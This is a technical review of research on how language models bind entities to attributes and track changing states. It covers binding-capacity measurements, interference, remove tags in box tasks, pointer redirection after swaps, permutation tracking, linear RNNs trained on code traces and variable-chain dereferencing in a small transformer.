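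Their main statistic, *k**, is the smallest *K* at which accuracy falls below the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy with a single binding. If chance is 4% and a model scores 96% with one binding, the midpoint is 50%. A *k** of 16 then means the model gets about half its answers wrong with 16 bindings, not that it can hold 16 reliably.

Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that a threshold can make a gradual decline look like a sudden collapse. Accuracies of 51% and 49% with ten bindings are practically the same, but in this example only the second would give a *k** of 10. For 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters, they therefore measured the whole curve. They converted each accuracy *p*(*K*) into the share of performance the model retains, where *b* is chance, and fitted a smooth curve to the results:

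$$
r(K) = \frac{p(K)-b}{p(1)-b}, \qquad \hat r(K) = \frac{1}{1+(K/K_{50})^{\beta}}.
$$

$K_{50}$ is the number of bindings at which the fitted curve falls to one half, and β, which ranged from about 0.5 to 1.8, is the steepness of the decline. Two models with the same $K_{50}$ can differ greatly in reliability. If both have a $K_{50}$ of 18, then according to the formula, a model with β = 1 retains 90% of its performance only up to two bindings, while a model with β = 1.8 does so up to about five.

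The 4% baseline is also lower than it should be for short lists. A model that retained which duties were in the list, but not who had each one, would be right half the time with two bindings and a third of the time with three. Its *k** would usually be 2 or 3, so a *k** of 3 is weak evidence of binding.

### Size, family and training recipe

Pythia-70M, the smallest model, was right only 7% of the time with a single binding, so the researchers excluded it. Three others (OLMo-1-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and OPT-6.7B) reached 24 bindings, the most the test allowed, so their limits are unknown. The table shows some of the results.

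| Models | *k** |
|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 3, 10, 24 or more, 16 |
| OPT 1.3B, 6.7B | 10, 24 or more |
| GPT-2 Medium, Large, XL | 3, 3, 3 |
| OLMoE | 6 |
| OLMo-2-7B, before and after three stages of assistant training | 16, 16, 16, 16 |

Capacity depended strongly on the training recipe, which here includes a model's data, architecture and period of development. The median *k** was 3 for older recipes and 16 for newer ones. The difference persisted when Ravulapalli and Chadha treated the ten model families, rather than individual models, as independent cases. But OPT-6.7B reached the ceiling with an older recipe, and OLMoE scored 6 with a newer one.

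Among the 12 smaller models, size predicted capacity better than the recipe did. $K_{50}$ grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size multiplied its capacity by about 1.8. Once the researchers accounted for size, the recipe had no detectable effect, though only three of the 11 models in that analysis had newer recipes.

The figures for individual models are rough. OPT-1.3B has a *k** of 10 but a $K_{50}$ of 38, though both are meant to mark the halfway point. The GPT-2 models scored 3 in the larger comparison, but in the second set of measurements they did too poorly with one binding to receive a score.

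A low score also doesn't mean a network is too small to do better. Researchers trained a transformer with only 5 million parameters on the task itself, and it learned to hold about 3.7 bindings, although they measured its capacity differently.

### Filler and competing values

Adding 256 tokens of filler reduced accuracy even with a single binding. The median drop in accuracy was 0.14, ranging from 0.02 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.54 in Pythia-410M.

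Whether filler also reduces the number of bindings a model can hold depends on the reference point. $K_{50}$ fell to a median of 54% of its former value when measured against the model's single-binding accuracy without filler, but only to 96% when measured against its lower single-binding accuracy with filler. If filler reduces a model's single-binding accuracy from 94% to 67%, for example, the model starts closer to the old midpoint of 49% and falls below it sooner, even if each added binding does no more harm than before. The apparent loss of capacity may therefore be mostly a general difficulty in retrieving anything.

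With eight bindings and no filler, eight models scored between 27% and 96%, all above the 12.5% expected from guessing among the listed duties. After 256 tokens of filler, they scored between 10% and 31%, and models with a higher capacity were not consistently more robust to the filler.

A model can also mistake a distractor for the answer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools", and asked for the latest value in each. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, and the wrong answers were often outdated values. Among 30 open models, larger ones resisted this interference better, but the size of the context window made no significant difference. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, found that early values interfered with later ones more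 than the reverse in all 39 models they tested.

### Why there is a limit

Accuracy alone can't show why a model fails. A model that stores every binding but can retrieve only half of them scores the same as one that loses half and can retrieve the rest. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which make different predictions about what happens inside the model.

| Explanation | What happens as bindings are added | Prediction |
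|---|---|---|
| Crowded labels | Binding labels become too similar to tell apart | The model confuses items with similar labels |
| Positional blur | The record of each item's order becomes less precise | The model names neighbouring items, mostly in the middle of the list |
| Competition in attention | The correct item receives a smaller share of attention | Attention misses the correct item, and sharpening it helps |
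| Interference between superposed vectors | The contents of several items mix in the same vector | The model fails even when it attends to the correct item, and removing the other contents helps |

When Feng and Steinhardt moved two labels close together, LLaMA 13B's performance fell to chance, which is evidence that crowded labels can cause failure. But they used only two pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that labels crowd together in long lists.

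Gur-Arieh and colleagues' swaps provide causal evidence for positional blur, which grew as the number of groups rose from 3 to 20. But the blur causes mistakes only if the lexical and reflexive mechanisms fail to compensate.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether position or overlap between the entities' vectors better predicted individual mistakes. Position predicted them moderately well, and overlap added almost nothing. But the wrong answers came from neighbouring items no more often than chance, which a simple version of the blur account doesn't predict. The test also provides little evidence about crowded labels or interference during retrieval. The researchers took the vectors at the entity tokens, which come before the duties and so can't contain information about them.

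The explanation based on attention starts from the fact that attention weights must add up to one. If the correct item's score exceeds each of *m* competing scores by Δ, its weight is

$$
\frac{1}{1+m e^{-\Delta}}.
$$

With Δ = 4, the correct item receives 98% of the attention when it has one competitor, 74% when it has 19 and 36% when it has 99. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang trained small transformers on the N-back task, in which the model reads a series of letters and decides whether each matches the letter *N* places earlier. Based on the results, they proposed that attention limits the models' memory.

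Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested this explanation against interference in 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. When the models missed a match, the most important attention heads had usually attended to the right letter. They had attended elsewhere in 16% of misses at *N* = 2 and about 8% at *N* = 3 and 4.

Gong then tried to correct each suspected cause and measured the effect on *d′*, a measure of how well a model tells matches from non-matches, which is 0 at chance. The models' median score was 2.57 at *N* = 1 and 0.91 at *N* = 4. Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads raised *d′* by a median of only 0.05. Removing half the information about letter identity from every earlier item except the correct one raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 cases. In Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the score at *N* = 3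 from 1.60 to 3.38. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

This is good evidence that the other letters cause the mistakes, but not that they do so only after attention has reached the right one. When a model wrongly reported a match because the same letter appeared at a neighbouring place, its attention was nearly always on that neighbour. The heads seem to attend to matching letters, so blurring the other letters would also keep attention from going to the wrong place, and some of the improvement may come from that. The edit also uses information the model lacks, because the experimenter has to know which letter is correct.

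Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, also found that models mix several remembered items in the same representation, and that suppressing information about the items improved performance. A two-layer transformer can learn to solve their tasks perfectly, so the limit is not built into the architecture. Gong found that accuracy declined as *N* increased in transformers with one attention layer, but not in those with a second layer and a suitable way of encoding position. The first layer can copy the earlier letter to the current position, and the second can compare it directly with the current letter.

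Interference thus has the strongest evidence from interventions that improve performance, but that evidence comes from letter sequences. None of these experiments removed the contents of competing items from a list of entities and attributes, so it is uncertain how much of the limit on binding comes from interference.

### Number of bindings or length of text

Adding bindings also makes a text longer, and Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge that their measurements don't fully separate the two effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded their lists to keep the length constant, and their results suggest that the number of groups matters more than length. The ABCDigits test in *Screening Is Enough* (2026) instead lengthens the text without adding bindings, by assigning numbers to the same 26 letters however long the text becomes.

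Wang and Sun kept the text the same length and changed how many of its 46 categories the model had to track. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two categories but right less than 5% of the time with all 46. Text length can't explain that difference. But every category appears in the text each time, so the experiment varies how many bindings the model must report, not how many it reads.

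Length alone also does not necessarily make a capable model fail. According to *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, Gemini 2.5 Flash could find a single fact anywhere in a text, even one nearly as long as the model could accept.

### Capacity in larger models

Capacities between 3 and 24 are for open models with at most 12 billion parameters, and much larger models can do far better. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 7,000 facts (about 195,000 tokens) about how strongly drugs act on their targets. The model answered every test question correctly at every list length. It also made no mistakes on 1,000 facts chosen to be easy to confuse, such as the strength of the same drug against two different proteins. Zahn and Chana had expected accuracy to fall as similar facts accumulated, and it did in GPT-4o, an older model, which scored zero with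 3,000 facts.

In this test, the drug, the target and the type of measurement together identify a single fact, so a model can find it by content without using its position in the list. Retrieval is harder when several items match the same description. In the MRCR test, described in LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, a long conversation contains repeated requests, and the model has to return the response to a specific one, such as the third request for a poem on some subject. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports March 2026 scores for a version with eight similar items in texts of up to a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

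High accuracy on single questions can also overstate how well a model handles tasks that need many bindings at once. If a model retrieves each of 20 bindings correctly 98% of the time, the chance that it gets all 20 right is between 60% and 98%, depending on how often the mistakes occur together. If the mistakes are independent, the chance is about 67%.

Manipulating remembered items is harder for models than repeating them. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 frontier models repeated lists of digits in order almost perfectly, but their performance collapsed when they had to reverse them.

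## What happens when an entity's state changes

Facts given early in a text can change later, and a model then has to answer from the new facts. Suppose the key is in Box 1, the ring is in Box 2, and the coin and the stamp are in Box 3. Three instructions follow: put the pen in Box 2, remove the coin from Box 3, and move the key from Box 1 to Box 2. The model then has to state what Box 2 contains.

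A model could keep a record of every box and update it after each sentence:

| After this sentence | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | key | ring | coin, stamp |
| Put the pen in Box 2 | key | ring, pen | coin, stamp |
| Remove the coin from Box 3 | key | ring, pen | stamp |
| Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2 | empty | ring, pen, key | stamp |

The model would then have the answer before it reached the question, whichever box the question was about. Alternatively, it could wait for the question before combining information from the earlier sentences. If the question is about Box 2, the model would gather the ring from the description, the pen from the first instruction and the key from the third. It could look up all three objects at once and would need no record of the other boxes. But this method goes wrong if the model ignores the order of the instructions,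 because putting the pen in a box and then removing it has a different result from removing it and then putting it back.

### Early evidence for a stored state

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) concluded that models represent the current state of the things a text describes. They studied BART and T5, which encode a whole text before generating a continuation. Kim and Schuster found that the study's probe for texts about beakers of coloured liquid succeeded almost only on trivial cases. The probe's accuracy was 75–76%, not far above the 62.7% from assuming that no beaker ever changes. It was right about every beaker in only 7.6% of cases for BART and 14.3% for T5.

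Li, Nye and Andreas found better evidence by intervening on the encodings of two texts. Both texts had the same opening description, but one ended with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other with an instruction to drain the second. In the encoding of the first text, they replaced the opening description of the second beaker with its encoding from the second text. The description's words were identical in both texts, so the two encodings of it could differ only in what the encoder had added from the later instruction. The mixed encoding matches no actual text, but a model that reads current contents from these activations should treat both beakers as empty. With the mixed encoding, T5's next instruction was compatible with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original encodings. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and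 16.1%.

This result doesn't carry over directly to models that process text from left to right. The encoders in BART and T5 let every token attend to every other token, so the activations at the opening description can reflect a later instruction. In a left-to-right model, later tokens can't change those activations, so the model would have to store an updated state at a later token.

A probe can also do part of the tracking itself. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, recovered the locations of objects in short stories from a frozen model's activations with 98.1% accuracy. But the probe first predicted where each person was and who held each object, then applied a fixed rule to infer each object's location from those predictions. The accuracy shows that the activations contain the necessary facts, but not that the language model had combined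 them.

### Gathering the operations when the question arrives

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang and colleagues used the box task with its operations to look for a stored state in three left-to-right models: Gemma 2 2B, CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the detailed results are for CodeLlama, which often gives incomplete answers. After a single put operation, the first object it named was correct 91% of the time, but it listed the exact contents only 19% of the time. The experiments therefore mainly concern how it chooses the first object.

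Tang and colleagues first trained linear probes on the activations at the last token. One set predicted which box each object was in, and another predicted whether the object was in the box named in the question. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was less than 30% accurate on CodeLlama's activations, where chance is about 12%. The second set was nearly 90% accurate, where chance is about 50%.

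The last token may not be the best place to look for the full state, because the model has already processed the question by then and no longer needs the contents of the other boxes. So the researchers also trained probes at the box number in each operation, where a model could first compute the box's new contents. In CodeLlama, these probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were actually there. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. But these probes used only the final layer, where a model mainly predicts the next word. The middle layers could still contain a record of the box's contents, so this test is weaker than the one at the last token.

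Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant information in parallel at the last token. If the models instead applied the relevant operations one after another in successive layers after reading the question, the earlier contents of the queried box should be readable in earlier layers than the final contents. In both CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 70B, the earlier contents were most readable in roughly the same layers as the final contents, only less accurately. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complex form, but all the probe results are consistent with this conclusion.

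This strategy can work partly because each operation names the object it affects. The last operation that mentions the key therefore determines where the key is, so a model doesn't have to replay the earlier steps.

### Putting, removing and moving

For put operations, CodeLlama follows the same steps as for the opening description, but largely different attention heads connect the object with its box. When the researchers substituted one set for the other, this preserved accuracy better than substituting any other group of heads, so the two sets appear to do the same job. The models also seem to mark the box number with what Tang and colleagues call an exist tag. Erasing this tag in certain early layers made CodeLlama omit the newly added object but still name the others.

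Removal is harder to study because the model succeeds by not naming the removed object. The researchers compared the logits for the same objects with and without a sentence that removes one of them. Adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text but raised the removed object's logit least, so that logit dropped relative to the others. It also dropped relative to the others, though by less, when the sentence removed the object from a box that the question was not about.

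To find the source of this suppression, Tang and colleagues trained a probe for each combination of 100 objects and seven boxes. Each probe classified the object as never in the box, currently in it, or removed from it. The probes detected a "remove tag" in early layers at both the object's name and the box number. For operations later in the text, probe accuracy fell at the box number but stayed roughly the same at the object's name.

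They then erased the tag at one word in one layer and let the model continue. Erasing it at the object's name in an early layer made the model name the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect in any layer. In the coin example, the model therefore appears to record that the coin is gone, not that it is gone from Box 3. This shortcut gives correct answers in the original box task because each object is in only one box. The same relative suppression appeared in Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which Tang and colleagues describe as having no code in their training data, so code training is unlikely to be its cause.

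To move an object, the model combines the two mechanisms, putting a remove tag on the object and an exist tag on its new box. This account doesn't explain why the remove tag, if it suppresses the key everywhere, doesn't also suppress it in Box 2. Presumably the exist tag outweighs it. The researchers also could not identify the heads that read the remove tag. When they patched a whole removal sentence to test whether the tag passes on the object's position, the answer changed as predicted only about 15% of the time.

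### Failures that the remove tag predicts

If a removal applies everywhere, a model should make mistakes that the original box task cannot reveal. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations and measured how often the model wrongly left out the object. In the failed cases, they then erased the remove tag in the single layer where erasing it worked best. The table gives CodeLlama 13B's result first and Llama 3.1 70B's second.

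| Situation | Question | Object wrongly left out | Failures corrected by erasing the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the text says to remove it from Box 0 | What is in Box 3? | 84%, 49% | 66%, 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | What is in Box 3? | 56%, 27% | 73%, 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | What is in Box 0? | 62%, 1% | 24%, 50% |

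The predictions hold well for CodeLlama. The two-pill case is the fairest test of a global tag, because an instruction to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it may name the wrong box, and a reader might also conclude that the hat should be removed.

The account fits Llama 3.1 70B less well. The model's answers almost always reflected the peach's return, so it must use the order of operations in some way. The 50% correction rate in that row is based on only a few failures. Tang and colleagues suspect that models also have a removal mechanism specific to each box, but that it is too weak to override the global tag. This mechanism may be stronger in the larger model.

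Erasing the tag corrected far fewer of CodeLlama's failures with the peach than with the pills. This makes sense because a model has to both stop suppressing the peach and recognise that the put operation came after the removal.

### Redirecting a pointer after a swap

A model can't track what a box contains by gathering the objects mentioned alongside it if an instruction says to move objects without naming them. In a case Oh and Demberg studied, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the text says to swap the items in Boxes S and R. A model asked about Box R should now answer "the sock", although no sentence mentions the sock together with Box R.

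Oh and Demberg propose that the model keeps the original bindings and changes which binding ID it looks for. If the text swaps the contents of two boxes, the model would look for the other box's ID when asked about either one. For any other box, it would look for that box's own ID.

Box R has ID 0 and Box S has ID 1, so the swap turns 0 into 1. The model then retrieves the object that has had ID 1 since the opening description, the sock. This is called retrieval-conditioned rebinding.

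Their first evidence comes from patching activations at different tokens in Gemma 2 9B. Information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the final token in later layers. Information about the boxes affected the answer mainly from the swap instruction onward. If the model had represented the full new state after the swap, information about the sock should have reached the answer through an updated representation of Box R.

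They also compared patching at the full stop after the swap with patching at the colon where the answer begins. Patching at the full stop mainly affected the answer about one box, while patching at the colon had stronger and more consistent effects on all three. This comparison is weaker evidence because the colon comes after the question and would carry the answer under either account. The updated state could also be spread over several words in the swap sentence, and patching one full stop would then miss most of it.

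Oh and Demberg then used path patching to find the attention heads involved. The heads fall into five groups, in the order in which information passes through them:

1. **Binding anchors** write information about the box into the residual stream.
2. **Swap position transmitters** pass this information along the swap instruction.
3. **Position updaters** use it to attend to the box whose binding now applies.
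4. **Dereferencers** bring the resulting pointer to the final token.
5. **Answer retrievers** use the pointer to attend to the sock and raise its logit.

The search scored all the heads in Gemma 2 9B at each stage and selected 145 in total. Pruning reduced these to 38. No binding anchors remained, possibly because the residual stream already contained what they would have added. The table shows how often the correct object had the highest logit among the candidates, for the full model, the circuit alone and random sets of the same number of heads.

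| Model | Full model | Circuit | Random heads | Heads in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

The random sets did about as well as guessing among three objects, so the circuits contain most of what the models need for this task. In every model except Llama 3.2 3B, the dereferencers helped select where the model retrieves the answer from.

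This account and the remove tag concern different operations and don't conflict. Oh and Demberg consider their results consistent with those of Tang and colleagues, since in both cases the model does much of the processing only after it has read the question. With named objects, it can then collect some and suppress others, whereas a swap requires it to redirect a pointer. Neither study tested the other's operations, so it is unknown how a model combines the two mechanisms when a text contains both kinds of operation.

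With only one swap, it is also hard to tell whether the model stores the updated state when it reads the swap or works it out when the question arrives. The model already holds information about the swap before the question, and "Box R now uses ID 1" is very close to an updated state. Longer sequences would distinguish the two possibilities more clearly. If the text next swaps the contents of Boxes S and T, the rabbit ends up in Box T. If the two swaps come in the opposite order, Box T contains the sock. Oh and Demberg found consistent results after adding more boxes and a distractor swap, but they did not study long sequences of dependent swaps.

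### Long sequences of reorderings

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied such sequences in models they had trained for the purpose, mostly Pythia-160M. Each text was a series of 100 permutations, or reorderings, of three or five objects, and the model had to give the resulting order after every step.

They considered several algorithms. A sequential algorithm applies one permutation per layer, so the state after ten steps would be available only in about the tenth layer. An associative algorithm combines neighbouring permutations instead. Given four permutations, it combines the first with the second and the third with the fourth, then combines the two results. This gives the right answer because the grouping doesn't matter as long as the order stays the same:

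$$
a_0a_1a_2a_3=(a_0a_1)(a_2a_3).
$$

The number of permutations that a token's activations cover doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps. Intermediate results such as the product $a_2a_3$ record only how the objects change places between two points in the sequence, not where any object is, so they aren't states.

Some models appeared to use the associative algorithm alone, while others also used a shortcut based on parity. A permutation's parity is whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce. Three objects have six possible orders, three of each parity. A model can find the parity of the whole sequence by counting how many of its permutations are odd. This rules out half of the orders, and the model then uses an associative procedure to choose among the rest.

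To distinguish these algorithms, Li, Guo and Andreas changed the first permutation in a sequence, then restored one layer's original activations from the first token up to a chosen token. The number of tokens they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially with the layer's depth. This matches the associative algorithm, in which information about the first permutation moves towards the end of the sequence in larger and larger jumps. In models that used the shortcut, restoring activations in the middle layers could recover part of the answer but leave its parity wrong.

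Probes showed the same difference. For three objects, a probe on models with the shortcut gave the correct order a probability of one third after about two layers, as expected if the activations hold only the parity. Attention heads in the early layers of these models attended mostly to odd permutations, and the researchers found no such heads in the other models. They found no evidence of a purely step-by-step algorithm in any model. They caution that a model could produce these patterns without following the proposed algorithm exactly.

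Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the length they had trained on, then failed abruptly on longer sequences. Models without the shortcut generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than models with it. As sequences grew, models with the shortcut continued to get the parity right after they had begun to get the exact order wrong.

These results differ from Tang and colleagues' finding that models don't process changes in successive steps. Tang and colleagues suggest that the named objects in their operations make intermediate results unnecessary. Training probably also contributes to the difference, because Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to report the state after every permutation, which ordinary text seldom requires. Their experiments show what a transformer can learn to do, but a general-purpose model may not do the same when reading a story.

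### The limit set by a fixed number of layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier ones. A 12-layer model that applied one update per layer could follow only about 12 dependent updates before producing a word. The associative algorithm could in principle raise this limit to 2¹², or 4,096, but a long enough sequence would still exceed it.

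The limit depends on the kind of update. For three objects, Li, Guo and Andreas describe a method that tracks only the parity of the swaps and a count of rotations modulo 3. A transformer can do this counting in a constant number of layers, however long the sequence. No constant-layer method is known for five objects, and none exists if a standard but unproved assumption about computational complexity is true.

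State-space models, a popular recurrent design, carry a state from each token to the next, but Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that their limits are very similar to those of transformers. Like transformers, they can't compose permutations in general, and the Mamba-style models trained for the paper struggled with state tracking.

Tang and colleagues cite theoretical research showing that transformers can relax the limit their layers place on tracking updates by writing out their reasoning. When a model writes "Box 2 now contains the ring and the pen", those words become part of its input, and it can use all its layers again for the next operation. It then needs to make only one update at a time, starting from the state it has written down. Tang and colleagues also suggest that writing out the reasoning helps because the model has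 to preserve its tags over a shorter stretch of text, but they did not test this.

### Recurrent networks trained on code traces

Some newer recurrent networks can make the necessary updates without writing anything down. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, studied DeltaNet, which stores information in a matrix *H* and updates it at each token:

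$$
H_i=(I-\beta_i\mathbf{k}_i\mathbf{k}_i^{\top})H_{i-1}+\beta_i\mathbf{k}_i\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}.
$$

The vector **k** has length 1 and selects what to change, **v** is the new content, and β controls the strength of the update. In the original design, β lies between 0 and 1. If it can go up to 2, the network can swap two rows of the matrix. With **k** = (1, −1)/√2 and nothing new to write,

$$
I-2\mathbf{k}\mathbf{k}^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},
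\qquad
I-\mathbf{k}\mathbf{k}^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The first matrix swaps the rows. The second, with β = 1, replaces both rows with their average, which erases the information about which value belonged to which variable.

Siems and colleagues turned permutations of five variables into records of Python sessions, with occasional print statements that reveal part of the current state. They trained models with 280 million parameters to predict the next token in sessions of up to 64 commands. DeltaNet with the wider range of β learned to track the variables and stayed accurate on longer sessions. The original DeltaNet and a transformer did not learn to track them reliably. Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, could learn simple swaps when print statements were frequent, but its accuracy fell quickly as they became rarer.

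In the successful network, one head in layer 12 set β close to 2 for most tokens. Restricting that head to the original range greatly reduced accuracy, while restricting any other head in the layer made no difference. The network therefore seems to perform the swaps in the way the equation allows.

Real programs are harder to track because they can change state without showing it. Suppose a program swaps *a* and *b* with a probability of one half and doesn't print whether it did. A model should then treat both orders as equally likely. If a later print statement rules one out, the model should raise the other's probability from 50% to 100%. This requires dividing by the remaining total, which a linear update can't do. Without that division, the remaining weight halves each round and falls below one millionth after 20 rounds. Siems and colleagues show that some sequences cause this kind of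 exponential decay in linear recurrent networks.

Real code also varies in how much its result depends on earlier steps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) measures this by counting the steps at which changing a variable could alter the final output. The count was very low for many Python functions from a standard test of code understanding and very high for many others.

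The same paper divides state tracking into four levels: variables that never change, variables that receive a new stated value, variables that have an amount added to their current value, and variables that exchange values. Putting a named object in a box is closest to the second level, and swapping the contents of two boxes belongs to the fourth. Transformers with 275 million parameters trained on these tasks did not fully learn the fourth level, even at the sequence lengths used in training. Recurrent networks learned it but eventually failed on longer sequences.

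The researchers also tested four frontier models from September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well when variables kept their values or were set to a stated value. When a variable's new value depended on its current one, or when variables swapped values, accuracy fell to chance as the texts reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

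## Following chains of variable assignments in programs

A program can give a variable its value indirectly. After `b = 8` and `q = b`, the value of `q` is 8, but the line that defines `q` doesn't contain that number. To find it, a model has to dereference `q`, going from `q` to `b` and from `b` to 8. Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer to follow chains of up to four such assignments in symbolic programs and examined how it learned to do so.

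### The programs

Each program has 17 lines. The first 16 each assign a digit or another variable to a variable, and the last names the variable whose value the model must give. Here is a shortened program of the same kind:

```
a = 3
c = a
b = 8
q = b
d = c
e = q
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, and reaching it takes three steps: `z` to `q`, `q` to `b`, and `b` to 8. The other lines are distractors. The chain from `d` to 3 is separate, while `e = q` branches off the chain from `z`. All three chains are the same length, so length doesn't reveal the answer.

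Wu and colleagues had to design the programs to prevent shortcuts, because models trained on simpler versions learned to answer without tracking variables. After the first line, each line has a 30% chance of containing a digit and a 70% chance of referring to an earlier variable. The generator chooses that earlier variable at random, weighting each by the cube of its chain's length. A variable three steps from its digit is therefore 27 times as likely to be extended as a variable one step away. This produces several long chains in each program, so the model can't answer by picking the longest. The final set contains equal numbers of questions that need one, two, three and four steps.

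The model has 12 layers with eight attention heads each, and 37.8 million parameters. It was trained from scratch on 450,000 of these programs and no other data. On 49,000 new programs, it was right more than 99.9% of the time. A second model did about as well even though its training data left out 10% of the combinations of variables and numbers, so memorised pairs can't explain the result.

### How the value reaches the answer

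Wu and colleagues traced the value by replacing the model's activations, one position and layer at a time, with activations from a program that had a different starting digit, such as 5 instead of 8. If the model's output changed to 5, that position carried the value at that layer.

The value appeared mainly at the tokens to the right of the equals signs. This fits the left-to-right flow of information, because the "b" in `q = b` comes after the "q" and can hold information about both.

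The table follows the value through the short program. Head 6.5 means head 5 in layer 6.

| The value moves from | To | Main attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| "8" in `b = 8` | "b" in `q = b` | 6.5, with some help from 7.7 |
| "b" in `q = b` | "q" in `z = q` | 7.2, 8.3, 9.4 |
| "q" in `z = q` | "z" in the question | 7.2, 8.3, 9.4 |
| "z" in the question | the final colon | 11.2, 11.3, 11.7 |

The two middle moves share a group of heads, and head 8.3 takes part in both. The model therefore seems to represent variables and values similarly at different steps of the chain, so one head can serve more than one step.

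For this to work, the activations at the token "8" must contain the information that it belongs to `b`, or the model could not match the later "b" to it. Wu and colleagues looked for this information in the activations entering layer 6. They reduced the 512 dimensions to 256 principal components, then trained one classifier to predict the digit and another to predict the name of the variable on the left of the equals sign. A penalty made each classifier use as few components as possible. The digit classifier kept 10 components and the name classifier kept 26, which happen to be the numbers of possible digits and letters.

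Swapping only the digit components between two programs had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name components did so in 87.08%. In the terms of the lookback account, the variable's name is the address and the digit is the payload. The models that answered questions about beliefs instead used the order in which characters and objects appeared as the address.

### What the model works out before the question

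Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model keeps a table of all the variables and updates it after each line. They trained linear probes on the activations at the end of each line to read the value of every variable. Even in the best layer, the probes correctly read only 30.87% of the variables that had a value and recovered the whole table 8.90% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model tracks only the bindings it needs to answer the question.

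That conclusion is hard to reconcile with left-to-right processing, because the model copies the 8 to "q" in `z = q` before it processes the question, and would do so even if the question were about `d`. Since distractor chains can't be identified before the question, the model presumably resolves many of them too. The probes may have failed because the values are spread over the right-hand tokens of many lines, with no complete table at the end of any one line.

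If so, this model does more of its computation in advance than CodeLlama appears to do in the box task, where the evidence suggests that CodeLlama gathers the relevant operations when the question arrives. Their very different training could explain this. A model trained only on chains of assignments benefits from resolving each line immediately, because the next line may refer to it.

### Three phases of training

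The model's accuracy rose in two jumps, separated by long periods with little improvement.

| Phase | Training steps | Accuracy | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–800 | about 12% | The answer is a digit |
| 2 | 1,200–14,000 | 56% | The answer is often the digit on line 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 34,000–105,400 | 99%, rising above 99.9% | How to follow the chain |

In the first phase, the model barely used the program. These programs contain five or six digits on average, so picking one at random would be right about a fifth of the time. Five more training runs with different random starting points went through the same three phases at slightly different speeds.

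The shortcut in the second phase works well because of how the generator builds programs. The first line always contains a digit because there is no earlier variable to refer to. A chain that starts there has the most lines in which to grow, and the generator then favours it for being long. The weighting that prevents the model from picking the longest chain therefore creates another shortcut. During this phase, the model was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. Accuracy improved more slowly on questions that needed only one step, because their answer could be on any line.

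Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer a possible reason for such plateaus. They show that the training signal for attending to a token is proportional to the attention the token already receives. Other things being equal, a token with 1% of the attention gets a signal one-fiftieth as strong as a token with 50%. A model that has learned to attend to something often useful is therefore slow to learn to attend elsewhere. Their theory is about competition from punctuation and other surface patterns, but the digit on line 1 could have a similar effect.

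### The shortcut survives

The trained model still uses the first-line shortcut. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has two or more steps, the model copies the digit directly to the final colon as early as layer 1, without passing it along the chain. Patching the colon just after that layer changed the answer in more than 80% of programs whose answer was on line 1, and this remained true for the rest of training.

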